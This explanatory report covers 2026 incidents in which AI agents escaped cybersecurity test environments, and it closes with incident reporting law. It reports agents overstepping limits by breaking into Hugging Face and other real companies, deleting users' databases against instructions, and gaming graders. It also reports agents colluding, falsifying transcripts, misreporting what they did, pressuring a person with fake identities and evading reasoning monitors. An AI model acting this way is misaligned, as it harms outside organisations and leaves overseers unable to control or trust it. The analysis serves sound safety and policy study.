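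Organisations rely on automated systems for card fraud, trading, some network defence and missile defence because a person's answer would come too late to matter. For loans, benefits, tax audits and strikes on buildings, the pressure to automate comes from cost or from a goal that somebody set, and an organisation could slow down if it wanted to.

In nearly all of these deployments, apart from the shopping agents, a wrong decision harms someone outside the organisation, such as an applicant, a farmer, a victim of fraud or a child in another country. These people differ in whether they can do anything about it. A bank's customer can move to another bank, with some inconvenience. Nobody can choose a different tax office, which is partly why Australia's automated welfare debts went on for so long. The families in Minab have even less recourse. The law that lets people claim damages from the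 US government excludes wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries, so there will be no damages case in which a judge could order the Pentagon to show what Maven recommended and who checked it.

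## Incident reports: where AI agents have already gone wrong

In April 2025, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued that companies would use their most capable AI systems internally before releasing them, and that the risk of losing control would be highest during this internal use. Pistillo and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the earlier paper, write that the first real incidents came in 2026, all began in internal deployment, and involved all the leading AI companies.

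This is mostly right, though "internal deployment" is a loose description. In the best-documented cases, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, not doing the company's ordinary work, and an outside firm had supplied the test for three of the four companies.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI left off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

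Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible because the flaw they relied on couldn't be used as intended. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

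The attack didn't help the agents cheat. Most had already worked out their flags by illegitimate means. Their messages show that they expected OpenAI's automatic grader to check how they had got the flags, but it didn't. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the attack, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked.

OpenAI got its first warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents caused an outage. The people who dealt with it didn't understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model had also given itself administrator access during a separate test.

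Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew an autonomous system was responsible but not whose it was, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day, ten days after the main attack began and eight weeks after the first warning. By the end of the month, it had found that its agents had reached more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

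METR's review is the main independent check on this account, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and it acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

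### One testing firm, three more companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. Claude had been playing a game in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that built the exercises.

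Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, broke in and reached a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it collected there to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

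Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

The search had also missed a case. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. It disclosed the incident in September.

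Meta and Google had used the same testing firm. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and breached another organisation (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Irregular attributed this to the problem that Anthropic had already described (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' servers but reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal made the incident public in September, and Google then confirmed it.

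| Company | What the agents were meant to do | What they did | How it came to light | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit flaws in test software, without internet access | Attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 10 days from the main attack, 8 weeks from the first warning |
| Anthropic | Break into fictional companies | Broke into real organisations in four incidents | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the first three, 8 months for the fourth |
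| Google | Take a similar hacking test | Got into three companies' servers | A newspaper report | About 4 months |
| Meta | Take a cybersecurity test | Broke into an outside service | Its own statement | 6 days after Anthropic's account |

Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same supplier, and at least Anthropic's and Meta's cases involved the same fault, so these four pieces of evidence are not independent. An organisation with a careful supplier might have seen no such incidents.

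At Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, an agent created fake identities online to pressure a person into approving malicious code, according to ABC News. Faulty isolation can't explain the case, because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The evidence from OpenAI supports Apollo's second claim, that the most capable internal systems would be the riskiest, because an unreleased research model drove most of the attack there. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Its unreleased research model behaved better than Mythos 5, which was about equally capable. But when Anthropic re-ran the research model from the same point, it usually continued the attack.

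### Were these alignment failures?

The argument against calling these incidents alignment failures is that testers had told the agents to hack, so the goal was intended. Test designers often make their targets look realistic, and Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it couldn't reach the internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the test has made a factual mistake. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure", meaning a fault in the software and arrangements around the model. Moon (2026) reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* that Google's case also began with a configuration error by its testing partner.

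A configuration error explains how an agent reached a real company, but not why it continued once there. A human security tester hired to break into one firm who ended up inside another would be expected to stop and call the client. OpenAI's agents often stated the problem themselves. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", noted that the goal was still to find a solution, and continued. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, so these models were capable of telling authorized from unauthorized access.

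Anthropic revised its view in September. Its first explanation had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. To test that explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model that saw the same results without the earlier context were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

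Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it was doing. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. This is reasonable, but ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

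I would count the OpenAI case as an alignment failure. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but its agents broke into other companies to get a passing grade. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and found that one training run had increasingly reinforced a milder version of it, in which agents probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Mythos 5 probably belongs in the same category. Opus 4.7 seems more likely to have misjudged what it was allowed to attack, because it was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Too little is public about the Google and Meta cases to classify them.

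None of these companies had decided to let agents act on other organisations' systems. They let the agents work without approval because they thought the agents couldn't reach any real systems. The first section's test for granted autonomy is based on what an organisation permits, so it would miss these cases. An agent's first serious failure may come where someone has misjudged what it can reach, rather than where someone has chosen to trust it with an important decision.

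### Agents that deleted their users' data

Outside the AI laboratories, the best-known failures involve coding agents. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly said the data couldn't be restored.

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The hosting company later recovered the data, but in the meantime the rental firms couldn't access their bookings.

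Responsibility is often disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours by deleting and rebuilding part of it. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose a destructive action and somebody had given it the power to carry it out. These cases look mostly like mistakes, since deleting the data served no apparent goal. The Replit case is harder to classify because the agent went against an explicit instruction. If it put finishing its task above the instruction, that would be a small alignment failure, but the agent's later explanations of its behaviour are poor evidence either way.

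### What incident databases count

Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its yearly totals come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. Many recent entries are deepfakes and scams, in which a person used AI to deceive someone and no agent made a decision. The increase therefore mostly reflects problems other than bad decisions by agents.

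The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. Its labels can be inconsistent. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the July attack as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) described breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud company, but justified its label on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred. It also reported that no agents left OpenAI's network.

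Anyone who counted both entries would count some events twice, once as harm and once as a possible future harm. Undercounting is also possible, since one headline about Anthropic covered three separate victims.

Neither database is a sound basis for ranking sectors by how often agents fail. Both draw largely on press coverage, so they tend to overrepresent technology companies and driverless cars. A bank that wrongly closed 80 money-laundering alerts, as in the previous section's example, wouldn't appear unless someone leaked the mistake. The databases also don't record how many decisions agents made in each sector, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

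### Why the number of reports misleads

The number of failures that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported failures = decisions × failure rate × chance of notice × chance of disclosure

Suppose an AI laboratory and an insurance company each have ten serious agent failures a month. The laboratory notices half of its failures and discloses half of those, so the public hears about 2.5 a month. The insurer notices one in ten and discloses one in ten of those, so the public hears about 0.1 a month. Public reports would make the laboratory look 25 times as dangerous as the insurer, although both have the same number of failures.

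A lack of public reports proves little in the second case. After six months the insurer would have had 60 failures, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming public, so the chance that none had become public would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. A regulator who took six months without reports as a sign of safety would be wrong about more than half of such insurers.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the events of summer 2026 show how quickly the chance of an incident being noticed can change. Anthropic went from no known break-ins to three in two days because it started looking, not because its agents had become more dangerous. The disclosures between July and September came partly from a series of searches, each prompted by the one before.

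The formula also treats every failure as equally likely to be discovered, which is probably wrong. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and its owner has reason to complain. Misbehavior by an agent that is trying to look good may go unnoticed for much longer. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages.

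Even an honest record can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Reports therefore probably understate alignment failures more than ordinary mistakes. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators, giving a personal view, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

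Human review can also be too slow. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them would take 100 weeks at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week. Anthropic would surely add reviewers in an emergency, but it would have to find people who understood the records.

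### Who has to report a failure

The law can raise the chance of disclosure, but only for failures that someone has noticed and that fit a legal definition.

| Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with driverless vehicles on American roads | Crashes, including many minor ones | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | Federal regulator; most details become public |
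| Makers of medical devices sold in the United States | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | Federal regulator; a public database |
| Frontier developers under California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
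| Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major harm to property | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National authorities |

The vehicle rules work best because a crash is hard to miss and a company has to report it whether or not its software was at fault. These reports are public, as are the safety recalls that Waymo issued in November.

The reporting rules for medical devices resemble those for cars but depend more on judgement. A manufacturer has to report when its device may have contributed to harm, and it often learns of this only from a doctor. If an eye test misses a disease and the patient loses some sight two years later, the doctor may not connect the two. So similar legal duties produce many reports about cars and probably far fewer about tests that miss disease.

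SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require a death, an injury or the kind of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The falsified records might meet that definition. Anthropic's incidents probably don't, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

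The EU has two sets of duties to report AI incidents. The set for high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules apply in December 2027. The other has applied since August 2025 and requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta did not, suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But these duties concern models on the EU market, and OpenAI didn't plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

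This leaves a gap where Apollo expected the greatest risk. An internal model can break into another company without clearly triggering any of the AI-specific duties in the table, although other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, may apply. The companies therefore had a lot of freedom over when to disclose. OpenAI disclosed its case two days after its own alarm, while Google, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, kept its case quiet for months.

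METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

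Most other users of AI agents have no comparable duty to report mistakes. An insurer generally doesn't have to tell a regulator that its agent wrongly refused a thousand claims, unless the refusals break some other rule. Armed forces disclose what they choose, as the Minab strike showed. Even the federal order on vehicles requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. They can't calculate an error rate for an insurer that publishes neither its agent's mistakes nor the number of claims it decided.
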